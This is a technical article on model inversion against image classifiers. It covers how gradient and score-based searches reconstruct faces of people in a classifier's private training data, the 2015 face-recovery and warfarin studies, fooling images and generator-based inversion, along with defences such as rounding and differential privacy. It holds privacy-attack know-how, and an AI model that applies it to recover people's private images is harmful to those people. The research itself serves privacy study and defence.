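# Model inversion and class-conditional image synthesis against classifiers with fixed weights

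## How inputs are found for a classifier whose weights are fixed

A model inversion attack uses access to a trained machine learning model to reconstruct information about its private training data. In most research on images, the model is a face classifier, the private data are photographs of the people it can tell apart, and the attacker tries to produce a picture of one of them. The survey *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (Fang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to a study of genomic privacy, in which the attacker knew some of a patient's attributes and inferred a genetic marker from a linear model for dosing the drug warfarin. A genetic marker has few possible values, so the attacker could try them all. An attacker can't try every possible photograph, because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, holds 150,528 numbers, and so must use the classifier's output to guide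 a search.

The same search can also produce an image that resembles nothing in the private data. Because of how a classifier computes its confidence, its output does not indicate which kind of image the search has found.

### Logits, softmax and confidence

An image classifier takes in pixel values and computes one raw score, the logit, for each class it knows. In a face classifier each class is a person. A function called softmax then converts the logits into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The number for a class is the classifier's confidence in that class:

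confidence in class k = exp(logit of k) / sum of exp(logit) over all classes

The class with the highest confidence is the predicted label. For three classes with logits (2, 1, 0), the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the confidences are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Only the differences between logits matter here, so adding 100 to all three leaves the confidences unchanged. The confidences also sum to 1 for every input, and the classifier has no output for "none of these". A face classifier given a picture of a bicycle will still divide its confidence among the people on its list. Confidence ranks the known classes against each other but does not directly measure how closely the input resembles the training data.

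### Moving the image instead of the weights

During training, the images stay fixed and the weights change. The training procedure computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct class (the cross-entropy), and then the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* that the gradient gives the direction and size of the weight change that lowers the loss. The procedure makes a small change of that kind and repeats the process over many images.

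Inversion keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the image instead. The attacker picks a class and a starting image, and each step changes the pixels slightly to raise the classifier's confidence in that class. The gradient shrinks as confidence rises. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) point out in *Plug & Play Attacks* that the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the chosen class's logit is the confidence minus 1. This derivative is −0.33 at a confidence of 0.67 and −0.007 at 0.993, so a search that is close to certainty has almost no gradient left to follow, whatever the current image is.

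Nearly all current attacks fit one template. In the notation of Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, lightly simplified, the attacker solves:

minimise over z: identity loss(T(G(z)), c) + γ × prior(z)

T is the target classifier, the trained model under attack, and c is the chosen class. G turns z into an image. The identity loss falls as T's score for c rises. The prior term penalises images that look unreal, and γ sets how much that penalty counts. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) uses essentially the same formula to describe the general step of the leading attacks. Attacks differ in their choice of z and G, and in which of the two they adjust.

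**Searching pixels.** In this method, z is the image itself and G leaves it unchanged. The prior is typically a hand-written rule, such as a penalty on abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Struppek and colleagues report that, without a stronger prior, pixel search produces some meaningful results on shallow networks but fails completely on modern deep ones.

**Searching latent codes.** The attacker first obtains a generator, a network that turns a vector of random numbers, called the latent code, into an image. The generator usually comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), where it is trained alongside a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. A generator trained on public photographs of faces produces a face-like image for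 almost any latent code. The attacker then freezes both the generator and the target classifier and searches over codes. The generator supplies most of the image prior, the knowledge of what real images look like. *The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2019) introduced this version for deep classifiers, with the discriminator's score as the prior term.

**Training a class-conditional generator against the fixed classifier.** Suhail and Sethi (2024), in *Network Inversion of Convolutional Neural Nets*, train a generator G that takes random numbers (a latent code) and an encoding of a class, and adjust its weights until the classifier assigns its images to that class. The loss is averaged over many latent codes and classes, whereas the other two variants run a new search for every image. Once trained, the generator produces a new image for any class in a single pass. Whether the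 images are recognisable depends on the other terms in the loss. In a follow-up, *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) used no term that compares the output with real photographs, and obtained images that the classifiers accepted with near-perfect confidence but that looked distinctly unlike the training data.

A related technique starts with more information than the three variants above, in which the attacker starts with only the name of a class. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) describes a GAN that receives all the logits a fixed classifier computed for one image and reconstructs that image from them.

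### Why high confidence is cheap

The identity loss does not compare the input with the training images, so confidence can rise without the input resembling them any better. For example, in a linear classifier with no constant term, each logit is a weighted sum of the input values. If an input gives the logits (2, 1, 0) from before, multiplying every input value by five changes the logits to (10, 5, 0) and raises the confidence in the first class from about 0.67 to about 0.993. Multiplying by seven instead raises it to 0.999. In both cases, the scaled input has the same pattern as the original and resembles the training data no better.

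Real classifiers are not linear, but many are close enough for the same argument to apply. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from weighted sums and rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function plus a constant. If an input is scaled up indefinitely, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because the regions are finite in number and convex. Each logit then changes at a constant rate, so the logit with the highest rate eventually exceeds the others by a growing margin, and the confidence in its class tends to 1. This holds for almost every starting input, under the mild condition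 that no two classes have identical weights in the region.

The theorem requires an unbounded input space, but pixel values lie between 0 and 1, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. To test what happens in practice, they scaled random noise images and found the smallest factor at which an ordinarily trained classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) and 28.1 for one trained on photographed house numbers. When they clipped the scaled noise to the permitted range of pixel values, at least 98.7% of the noise images still received more than 95% confidence.

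Another of their tests is closer to inversion. They started from smoothed noise and searched for the most confidently classified image they could reach by changing each pixel by at most 0.3. Average confidence reached 1.000 on all four datasets. The images they printed show no structure that resembles the training data.

The same paper shows that radial basis function networks, which score an input by its distance from the training points, behave differently. They spread their confidence almost evenly over the classes when the input is far from those points. But most attacks and defences in this field concern deep ReLU networks or their near relatives. For those, a confidence of 0.99 at the end of a search is weak evidence that the search has found anything private, because the search was maximising that confidence.

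### Four things a search can return

Attacks on classifiers seldom try to recover a copy, or near copy, of a particular private training photograph, though that would be the most damaging result. Struppek and colleagues state that they, like many before them, try to reveal the targeted person's characteristics rather than recreate the original pictures.

What they hope for is a class representative, an image that no camera ever took but that shows the features common to a class. How much this discloses depends on what the class contains. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, argued that inversion as then practised yields an average of the features that characterise a class. In a face classifier every photograph in a class shows the same person, so the average is recognisable as that person and the privacy loss is real. When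 they ran the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier, where one class holds many different aeroplanes and another many different dogs, the ten resulting images showed no recognisable object at all. (Membership inference, the subject of their paper, is a separate attack, in which someone who already holds a record tries to find out whether it was in the training data.)

A search can also return a convincing face that belongs to someone other than the target, or to nobody. Struppek and colleagues show three generated images that a target classifier assigned to one person with scores close to 1.0, although none of them shares that person's characteristic features. Part of their explanation is that a classifier only needs to learn whatever separates its classes. If only one man in the training set has a white beard, the beard could be most of what the weights encode about him, and any face with a white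 beard might then be classified as him. The attacker has no photograph of the target to compare with the result, and so can hardly tell whether the search has found the right face.

The search can also produce images with no visible content. Zhang, Jia and colleagues got such images when they ran the older pixel search against deep face classifiers, which still assigned the images to the intended people. An attacker can at least see that these images are worthless.

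### Access, datasets and attack accuracy

How the search proceeds depends on what the attacker can observe. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks*, a survey organised around this question, separate several levels, of which three matter for classifiers:

- **White-box access:** the attacker has the architecture and the weights and can compute gradients, as the three variants above assume in their basic form.
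- **Score-based access:** the attacker sees only the output scores. They suffice to rank candidate images, so the search can continue by trial and selection, at the price of more queries.
- **Label-only access:** the attacker sees only the predicted class and has to work from the points where the label changes, or train a substitute model that imitates the target.

Anyone who holds a copy of the model has white-box access to it. Struppek and colleagues mention leaks, data breaches and malicious cloud providers as ways an attacker could get a copy.

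The usual target is a closed-set identity classifier, which has one output for each person on a list that is fixed once training ends, and assigns every face to someone on that list. Face recognition services often instead compare embeddings (vectors computed from faces) with stored ones.

Three collections of photographs recur in the experiments. FaceScrub contains 530 people, all actors and actresses. CelebA has 202,599 images of 10,177 people, and researchers commonly train the target classifier on the 1,000 who appear most often. They usually train the generator on Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ). Its pictures show the whole head and the background at high resolution, while the other two collections consist mainly of faces at lower resolution, so a search using an FFHQ generator has to overcome a difference in style as well as find an image of the target person.

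"Private" and "public" describe the roles that images play in these experiments. The faces are those of celebrities, and the private data are the images that trained the target classifier and that the simulated attacker may not see. Zhang, Jia and colleagues, for example, took 30,000 CelebA images of 1,000 people as private data and drew their public data from the remaining images, with no person in both. Because of this separation, the generator captures what faces look like in general, but anything it shows about a specific private person has to come from the target classifier or from luck.

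To measure success at scale, the same authors introduced attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions that a judge assigns to the intended person. The judge is normally an evaluation classifier, a second network trained on the same private data. They required it to differ from the target classifier because a reconstruction may exploit quirks of the target yet look meaningless to a person. Papers often also report top-5 accuracy, which counts a reconstruction as successful if the intended person is among the judge's five highest-scoring classes. Random guessing on FaceScrub would give a top-1 accuracy of about 0.2%. Against undefended classifiers, with white-box access and a ready-made generator, Zhang, Lan and colleagues measured about 86% on FaceScrub and 73% on CelebA. These figures depend on the judge's accuracy. Ho and colleagues checked reconstructions that had passed and found that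 a judge that learned the same task from the same photographs can share the target's mistakes.

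## Faces recovered from confidence scores in 2015

Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) coined the term "model inversion" in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, the warfarin study that began this line of research. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the right dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. Medical researchers publish linear models that predict the dose from a patient's age, height, weight, race, other medication and variants of these genes. Fredrikson and colleagues asked whether someone who has such a model and knows a patient's dose can infer which variants the patient has.

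VKORC1 comes in three variants, so the attacker completes the patient's record with each variant in turn, runs the model and compares the predicted dose with the real one. The attacker then weights each variant by its frequency in the population multiplied by the probability of an error that size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the variants are equally common and the model's errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 8 mg a week. If the model predicts 40, 31 and 22 mg a week for the three variants and the patient takes 24 mg, the predictions miss by 16, 7 and 2 mg, which gives relative weights of 0.14, 0.68 and 0.97. The third variant is the best guess, with a probability of about 0.54. If other attributes are unknown too, the attacker sums over all their possible values.

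Fredrikson and colleagues trained the dosing model on 2,644 patients. Their attack guessed a patient's VKORC1 variant correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common variant. A model built specifically to predict the gene was about 5 percentage points more accurate than the attack. The attack was about 3 points more accurate on VKORC1 for patients in the training data than for 853 other patients. For CYP2C9, it was no more accurate than guessing.

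That last difference, though small, affects what counts as a leak. Shokri and colleagues object in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that the link between gene and dose is a scientific fact about all patients, including those who never took part in the study. A face classifier differs because most of what its weights encode about a person comes from that person's photographs.

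### Privacy against dosing accuracy

The same study tested differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single patient's record can change the model much. A smaller value of the parameter ε means more noise. At ε = 1 the attack beat guessing on VKORC1 by only 5 points, but by ε = 20 most of the protection was gone. Fredrikson and colleagues then simulated a 90-day clinical trial in which the models set the starting doses. At ε of 5 or below, the risk of stroke, bleeding or death was higher than when everyone got the same starting dose, by a factor of up to 1.26. Patients did better than on the fixed dose only at ε of 20 or more, so no setting protected both genetic privacy and patients' health.

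Part of the trouble was how the noise was added. Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015), in *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression*, added it to the finished model's coefficients and got accurate dosing on the same data even at ε = 0.1, but their models were easier to invert because they contained less noise. *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) finds a noise level for the warfarin data that gives the gene meaningful protection and keeps the dosing error satisfactory. However, its analysis concerns how well an attacker could tell apart the models that result from the three possible values of a patient's gene, so it covers only what the patient's own record adds to the model. A model that doses well still contains the general link between gene and dose, which an attacker can use.

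### From three variants to 10,304 pixels

The face pictures in the next study measure 92 by 112 pixels, or 10,304 numbers, so the method used for the gene, trying every possible value, is infeasible.

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, got around this by using the confidence that many commercial prediction services returned along with the label. Their attacker knows a person's name, which is one of the classifier's labels, and has no photograph. The search runs as follows:

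1. Start from a blank image, with every pixel at 0.
2. Compute the cost, which is 1 minus the target classifier's confidence in the chosen person.
3. Change all the pixels a little in the direction that lowers the cost fastest (the gradient times a step size of 0.1).
4. For one of the three models, clean up the picture.
5. Repeat up to 5,000 times, but stop early if 100 steps bring no improvement or the cost passes a threshold. Return the image with the lowest cost.

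The paper describes its stopping threshold of 0.99 inconsistently. In the pseudo-code, the algorithm stops once the cost falls to 0.99 or below, which requires a confidence of only 1%. With 40 people to choose from, a blank starting image could easily meet that condition. In the prose, the algorithm stops when the cost is at least 0.99, which makes no more sense. The intended threshold was presumably a confidence of 0.99.

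This is the pixel search described earlier, without even a hand-written prior.

The target classifiers learned from a collection of greyscale portraits by AT&T Laboratories Cambridge, with 40 people and ten pictures of each. Seven pictures per person went into training and three into validation. Fredrikson and colleagues attacked three kinds of model:

| Model | Structure | Error rate | Average time per face | Average steps |
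|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | pixels feed the 40 logits directly | 7.5% | 1.4 seconds | 5.6 |
| Multilayer perceptron | one hidden layer of 3,000 units | 4.2% | about 21 minutes | 3,096 |
| Stacked denoising autoencoder | hidden layers of 1,000 and 300 units | 3.3% | about 11 minutes | 4,729 |

The clean-up step applies only to the autoencoder, a network whose layers learn to compress an image and rebuild it. For this network, the attacker searches over the compressed codes of the first layer instead of over pixels. At each step the attacker decodes the code into a picture, applies a denoising filter and then a sharpening filter, and encodes the result again. Later attacks similarly search over a generator's latent codes, but that generator is usually trained on public photographs, whereas the decoder here is part of the target classifier and was trained on the private ones.

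### Why softmax regression gives up a face

Softmax regression took fewer than six steps on average and gave the clearest faces. The algebra explains both.

In this model, each person j has a weight vector w_j with one number per pixel, and the logit for j is the sum of the pixels multiplied by those weights, plus a constant. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023), in *Inverse classification with logistic and softmax classifiers*, give the gradient of the negative log-confidence with respect to the input. Moving against it changes the image in this direction:

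w_k − (p_1 w_1 + p_2 w_2 + … + p_40 w_40)

Here k is the chosen person and p_j is the current confidence in person j. The term in brackets is the average of all the weight vectors, weighted by confidence. The 2015 cost uses the confidence itself rather than its logarithm, which multiplies the step by p_k without changing its direction.

Each person's weight vector has one entry per pixel, so it can be displayed as an image. If the confidences start out roughly equal, the first step adds the target's vector to the blank image and subtracts the average vector of all 40 people, leaving what distinguishes the target from the others. Later steps do the same, but subtract more of the vector of anyone the classifier still confuses with the target. As p_k approaches 1, the confidence-weighted average approaches w_k and the steps shrink to zero. Because the search starts at zero, the final image is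 a weighted sum of the 40 weight vectors.

Such a vector looks like a face because of how it is trained. Each training step on a picture of person k adds a little of that picture to w_k, and each step on a picture of somebody else subtracts a little of that other picture, in proportion to the confidence the classifier wrongly gave to k. If the weights start near zero, w_k ends up close to a weighted sum of the training photographs, with k's seven pictures counted positively and the rest negatively. The result is a class template that contains a blend of k's private photographs, but not any single one of them.

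Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada note that the negative log-confidence is a convex function of the image, so a search can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, while the negative confidence is not convex. When they add a penalty for moving away from a given starting image to the negative confidence, the result has local minima, apparently including a useless one very near the starting image. The factor p_k in the gradient of the negative confidence also makes the early steps very short. At a confidence of 1/40, a step is 40 times shorter than with the logarithm.

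### Why the deeper models gave blurrier faces

The search returned a faint outline of the features for the perceptron and a much blurrier image for the autoencoder. In the perceptron, the pixels feed 3,000 hidden units, and only those units feed the logits. The gradient is therefore a weighted sum of 3,000 first-layer vectors, with weights that change as the image changes. The network can classify well with the right combination of units, so no single vector has to resemble any person.

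Later measurements on other networks fit this account. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) finds that, in classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, at most three or four of each network's 1,000 first-layer vectors resemble a training image. Gradient search on these networks gave noisy or blurry class representatives. The autoencoder is further limited because every candidate picture has to pass through a decoder that rebuilds it from a compressed code.

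The ranking also complicates a claim in *Deep Models Under the GAN* (2017), that a model either learns successfully or keeps its data private, because the autoencoder made the fewest mistakes but gave the worst pictures. How much this particular search recovers seems to depend less on the classifier's accuracy than on whether its weights act directly on pixels.

### The line-up

To test whether the reconstructions identified anyone, Fredrikson and colleagues hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw one reconstruction and five photographs, and either chose the matching person or answered that the person was not there. The target was among the five in 80% of the trials. In another 10%, a real photograph replaced the reconstruction, to check how well people do at the task. Three workers answered each question, each earning 8 cents plus a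 5-cent bonus if they were right.

For softmax regression, workers answered correctly 75% of the time overall, compared with about 17% for random choice among six options. The figure in the paper's introduction is "above 80%". When the target was present, workers picked the right person up to 87% of the time. They did worse with the other two models, but still at least twice as well as chance.

"Skilled" workers were close to 95% accurate on softmax regression, but the way they were selected inflates this figure. Workers counted as skilled only if they had completed at least five of the tasks and got at least 75% of them right. The line-up was also fairly easy because the wrong faces were drawn at random from the collection, so a beard or a pair of glasses could be enough to identify the right one. Still, the attacker started with only a name and a model, and most workers could tell whose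 face had been recovered.

### Working from scores alone

The attacks described so far assume white-box access. With only the scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient by slightly changing one pixel at a time and measuring how the confidence changes. This takes about two queries per pixel, or some 20,600 for a single gradient, according to Fredrikson and colleagues. On softmax regression, the resulting faces looked identical to the white-box ones and took about a minute each. For the other two models, the researchers estimated 50 to 80 days per face at 70 milliseconds per query. This is consistent with the query count, since one gradient takes 24 minutes at that speed and these searches needed thousands of gradients. The one-minute figure can't include such a delay, so it must describe a model running on the attacker's own machine.

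An attacker who wants many faces can use fewer queries by copying the model first. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) describes an attack on the same softmax model that reconstructs its weights from 41,216 queries and then inverts the copy. The faces recovered from the copy were visually indistinguishable from those recovered from the original. Recovering all 40 people this way took about a twentieth of the queries that 40 separate score-based searches would have needed. Once the attacker has the copy, further faces require no queries, so making each face take many queries to recover offers little protection.

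Fredrikson and colleagues also tested a simple defence on the softmax model, rounding the confidence before returning it. With rounding to the nearest 0.05, the score-based search no longer produced a recognisable face, and at 0.1 it produced no image at all. The attacker estimates the gradient by comparing two queries that differ slightly in one pixel. That difference moves the confidence by much less than 0.1, so both queries usually return the same rounded number and the estimated slope is zero. A blank image makes this worse, because its confidence is likely to be near 1/40, which rounds to 0.

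The abstract concludes that one can avoid such attacks "with negligible degradation to utility". One model and one search are thin evidence for that claim, and the paper acknowledges that attacks adapted to the defence were not tested. An obvious adaptation is to change many pixels at once, by enough to move the rounded score, and later attacks need no scores at all. Rounding does nothing against someone who holds the weights. Rounded scores also still reveal information about the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* found that rounding to one decimal place, as coarse as the setting that left the face search with no image, lowered the accuracy of membership inference on a set of shopping records only from 92% to 89%.

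## Generators that fabricate inputs a classifier accepts with near certainty

Fredrikson and colleagues recovered their clearest faces from softmax regression, the only model they tested whose weights all act directly on pixels. The search is less constrained in a deeper network, and it can reach near-certain confidence with an image that nobody would recognise.

### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved images that a classifier accepts with near certainty, using only the classifier's scores. Their algorithm keeps the highest-scoring image found so far for each class, so a single run yields an image for every class. At each step it picks one of these images at random, mutates it and runs the result through the classifier. The new image replaces the stored image for any class in which it scores higher.

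Nguyen and colleagues represented the images in two ways. In the pixel encoding, each pixel value starts as random noise and mutates independently. In the pattern encoding, a small network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, and mutations change the network. Because the network is built from functions such as sines and Gaussians, its pictures tend to have symmetry and repetition. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had already used this encoding to breed recognisable pictures by selecting the ones they liked, and Nguyen and colleagues hoped that selecting by a classifier's scores would produce recognisable pictures too.

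"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" first uses evolved images to attack LeNet, a small network with a 0.94% error rate on the handwritten digits of MNIST. With the pixel encoding, every run reached 99.99% confidence for all ten digits in fewer than 50 generations, and the images look like television static. The pattern encoding reached the same confidence with strokes and bars that are unrecognizable as digits.

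AlexNet, trained on the 1.3 million photographs and 1,000 classes of ImageNet, was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations of the pixel encoding, the median confidence across the classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image with at least 99% confidence. The pattern encoding reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs that it classified correctly was 86.7%, so its confidence could not separate the evolved pictures from photographs.

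The pixel encoding's low figure was largely due to a short search. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the experiment and got a median confidence of 25.89% with the original 8,000 queries per class, but 99.91% with 50,000. They also tried a much simpler search that starts from a black image, changes one colour channel of one pixel at a time and keeps the change if the confidence rises. With 50,000 queries per class, this search changed less than 4% of the pixels and reached median confidences of 96.85% on AlexNet, 98.02% on the newer ResNet-50 and 99.61% on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer and the easiest of the three to fool. Models that output embeddings instead of class scores have the same weakness. In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) made nearly blank images that CLIP, an image-and-text model, matched to the intended one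 of 1,000 class descriptions 94.1% of the time.

The patterned images share visible features with their assigned classes. The one for "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the one for "baseball" has red stitching on white. Many repeat a single element, and removing some of the copies usually lowered the classifier's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the network responds more to local features than to an object's overall structure. Their main explanation for the high confidence is that the region of possible images a classifier assigns to a class can be far larger than the region the training images occupy.

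That region can be large because a layer that turns the 784 pixels of an MNIST image into ten numbers ignores at least 774 independent directions of change. Noise added along those directions does not change the output. In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) worked backwards from a desired output through small fully connected networks, adding such noise at every layer. The resulting images scored at least 0.9 for the chosen digit. Images from a one-layer network somewhat resembled digits, but those from networks with two or more layers looked random. With a different search, they found equally random-looking inputs for a large transformer that classified 99.8% of real digits correctly.

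Some fooling images also work on networks that were not used to make them. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same top class for 64.4% of the images evolved against one of them, though both gave at least 99% confidence for only 6.1%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures, gave the same top class for about 20%, still far above chance with 1,000 classes. When the search used the average scores of three different networks, it still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 classes within 4,000 generations.

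### Retraining with an extra class

Nguyen and colleagues found that retraining an MNIST network to recognize fooling images did not protect it from new ones. They added a class for fooling images, retrained the network, and ran the evolutionary search again on the new network. They repeated this until they had fourteen retrained networks, each trained on the images that had fooled its predecessors. By the end, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set, but a new search still reached a median confidence of 99.15%.

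The published error rates imply that the last network misclassified only about 2 of the 2,300 old fooling images kept out of training. Anyone who tested it only on those images would have concluded that the remedy worked.

On ImageNet, the remedy did seem to work. One round of retraining with 9,000 fooling images reduced the median confidence that a new search could reach from 88.1% to 11.7%. The researchers suspect that patterned images are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits. In support of this, the retrained network put 45 of 70 PicBreeder images into the fooling class, although people can recognise what they show. The network had apparently learned the style of the pattern encoding, which would not help much against a search that produces images in another style.

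Gupta and colleagues got a less encouraging result on ImageNet. The table gives the median confidence their searches reached before and after retraining with 10,000 fooling images:

| Network | Pattern encoding | Pixel encoding | One pixel at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81% → 83.97% | 99.91% → 99.72% | 96.85% → 97.24% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62% → 60.05% | 79.51% → 2.60% | 98.02% → 99.72% |
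| ViT-B/16 | 79.48% → 75.42% | 99.49% → 99.95% | 99.61% → 99.99% |

Only ResNet-50 under the pixel encoding became much harder to fool. The single-pixel search was allowed three times as many queries after retraining, so its figures show that it still succeeds, but not that it succeeds as easily as before. Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer, which leaves the network computing the same features, whereas Nguyen and colleagues ran a full training of about ten days. This difference could explain why AlexNet improved so much in 2014 and so little in 2025, but neither study tested that.

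### One generator for every class

Suhail and Sethi train a generator against the frozen classifier. Once trained, it makes each new image in a single pass, whereas an evolutionary algorithm has to search for each one. They tested this method, called network inversion, on small convolutional networks trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10. *Network Inversion and Its Applications* (Suhail, Tang and Sethi, 2024) gives the fullest account.

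The simplest design gives the generator a latent code and a class label, and trains it with the cross-entropy between that label and the classifier's output. According to *Network Inversion of Convolutional Neural Nets*, this leads to mode collapse, in which the generator makes only a few different images. This happens because the loss is lowest when every image gets a confidence of 1 in its class, which the generator can achieve with one image per class. Varying the output with the latent code does not lower the loss further.

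**Vector conditioning** replaces the label given to the generator with a probability distribution P. For N classes, the method draws N numbers from a normal distribution and applies softmax to them to get P. The largest entry marks the intended class, and the generator has to learn that its position matters. P also serves as a target for the classifier's output. Because P differs from draw to draw, the generator can no longer minimize the loss by producing one image per class.

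**Matrix conditioning** supplies the class a second time, halfway through generation. Once the generator has expanded its input to an N by N grid, the method attaches a matrix of the same size that contains ones in the row and column matching the class and zeros elsewhere. For class 3 of 10, row 3 and column 3 contain ones. The generator then enlarges the result to full image size. Heavy dropout, which switches off random units during training, adds further variety.

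The generator minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

L = α·KL + β·CE + γ·Cos + δ·Ortho

- KL = Σ P_i log(P_i / Q_i)
- CE = −log Q_c
- Cos = 1/(B(B−1)) · Σ cos θ_ij, summed over all pairs of different images
- Ortho = 1/B² · Σ (G_ij − I_ij)², summed over all pairs, including each image with itself

Q is the classifier's output for the generated image, c is the intended class and B is the number of images in the batch. The last two terms use each image's features, the activations in the classifier's last hidden layer. θ_ij is the angle between the features of images i and j, G_ij is their dot product, and I_ij is 1 if i equals j and 0 otherwise.

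The KL divergence is zero when the classifier's output equals P, and the cross-entropy is zero when the confidence in class c is 1. These two aims conflict. With ten classes, the largest entry of P is typically only about 0.3. For a given P, the weighted sum of the two terms is lowest at

Q = (αP + βy) / (α + β)

where y is the one-hot vector for class c, with a 1 for that class and 0 for all others. If α and β are equal, the best confidence in class c is therefore about 0.65. If β is ten times α, it is about 0.94. The soft targets hold the confidence below 1.

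The cosine and orthogonality terms reward variety. If the features have length 1, G_ij is the cosine of the angle between the features of images i and j, so the orthogonality term is lowest when the features of different images are at right angles. Both terms also apply to images of the same class. Real images of one class usually have similar features, because the logits are weighted sums of those features. By pushing the features of same-class images apart, the two terms probably also push the generator away from images that resemble the training data.

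Suhail and colleagues report that the classifier assigned the intended label to more than 95% of their generated images. Using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into recurring components, they found that generated images activate different components from training images of the same class. They show the variety of the generated images in pictures and plots, but give no number for it and don't count how many distinct images plain label conditioning produces.

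### Counterfeits

For their "confidently classified counterfeits" of 2025, Suhail and Sethi made what they describe as two changes. They replaced the soft vector P with a one-hot vector, and they applied the KL divergence between that vector and the classifier's output. The second change adds nothing new, as the definition shows:

KL = Σ P_i log P_i − Σ P_i log Q_i

When P is one-hot, the first sum in the KL divergence is zero (taking 0 log 0 as 0) and the second reduces to −log Q_c. The KL divergence then equals the cross-entropy, so the first two terms of the loss combine into −(α + β) log Q_c, and the KL term only increases the weight on the cross-entropy.

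The main change is the removal of the soft targets. Without them, nothing in these two terms holds the confidence below 1, so in the example with equal weights the best confidence rises from about 0.65 to 1. However, a one-hot vector contains only the label, so variety has to come from the latent code, dropout and the two diversity terms.

The published evidence is thin. It is mainly a figure showing generated images for the ten classes of each of the four datasets, with the classifier's confidence printed beside them. The paper doesn't report average confidence, a success rate or distance from the training data. The classifiers have few layers, and no image is larger than 32 by 32 pixels. The ImageNet experiments with 1,000 classes are much stronger evidence that trained networks can be confident about unrecognisable images. The counterfeits add a fast way to make such images, at least for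 small networks. They also illustrate why judging a face attack by the target classifier's own confidence can lead to counting fabrications as recovered faces, and why high confidence is no better evidence of recovery when the model has a defence.

### Steering the generator towards the training data

The same generator can also aim for images that resemble the private data. Suhail and Sethi (2024), in *Network Inversion for Training-Like Data Reconstruction*, already used one-hot vectors for this, so whatever separates their reconstructions from the later counterfeits has to come from the other terms they added to the loss:

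- **Stability:** the method changes the pixels of each generated image slightly and computes the KL divergence and cross-entropy again on the altered copy. The idea is that a classifier is less sensitive to small changes around its training images than around random inputs.
- **Small weight gradients:** this term is the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to the classifier's weights. Training has already reduced the loss on the training images, so that gradient should be small for them.
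- **Valid pixels:** a penalty applies to values below 0 or above 1.
- **Smoothness:** a penalty applies to large differences between neighbouring pixels.

The gradient term largely rewards confidence a second time. The gradient with respect to the weights passes through the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits, which almost vanishes near full confidence, so a fabricated input that the classifier accepts with near certainty usually has small weight gradients too. The pixel penalty is zero for any valid image, including random noise, and the smoothness term is a general image prior that contains nothing about the private data. Most of the pull towards the training data must therefore come from the stability term, though the paper has no experiment that removes one term at a time.

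The reconstructions look like digits, clothes and house numbers, but less clearly like the objects in CIFAR-10. For SVHN, the researchers used a cleaned version with one digit in each image. They trained classifiers on 1,000, 10,000 and 60,000 images from MNIST and FashionMNIST, and on 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The reconstructions got worse as the training set grew, as one would expect if the method depends partly on memorisation, since a network can memorise a small set more easily. The clearest pictures therefore come from classifiers trained on far less data than usual.

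A follow-up attached numbers to the resemblance. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Privacy Preserving Properties of Vision Classifiers*, compared each reconstruction with the most similar training image, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which combines brightness, contrast and structure and is 1 for identical images. The averages were:

| Classifier | MNIST | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
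|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Vision transformer | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional network | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

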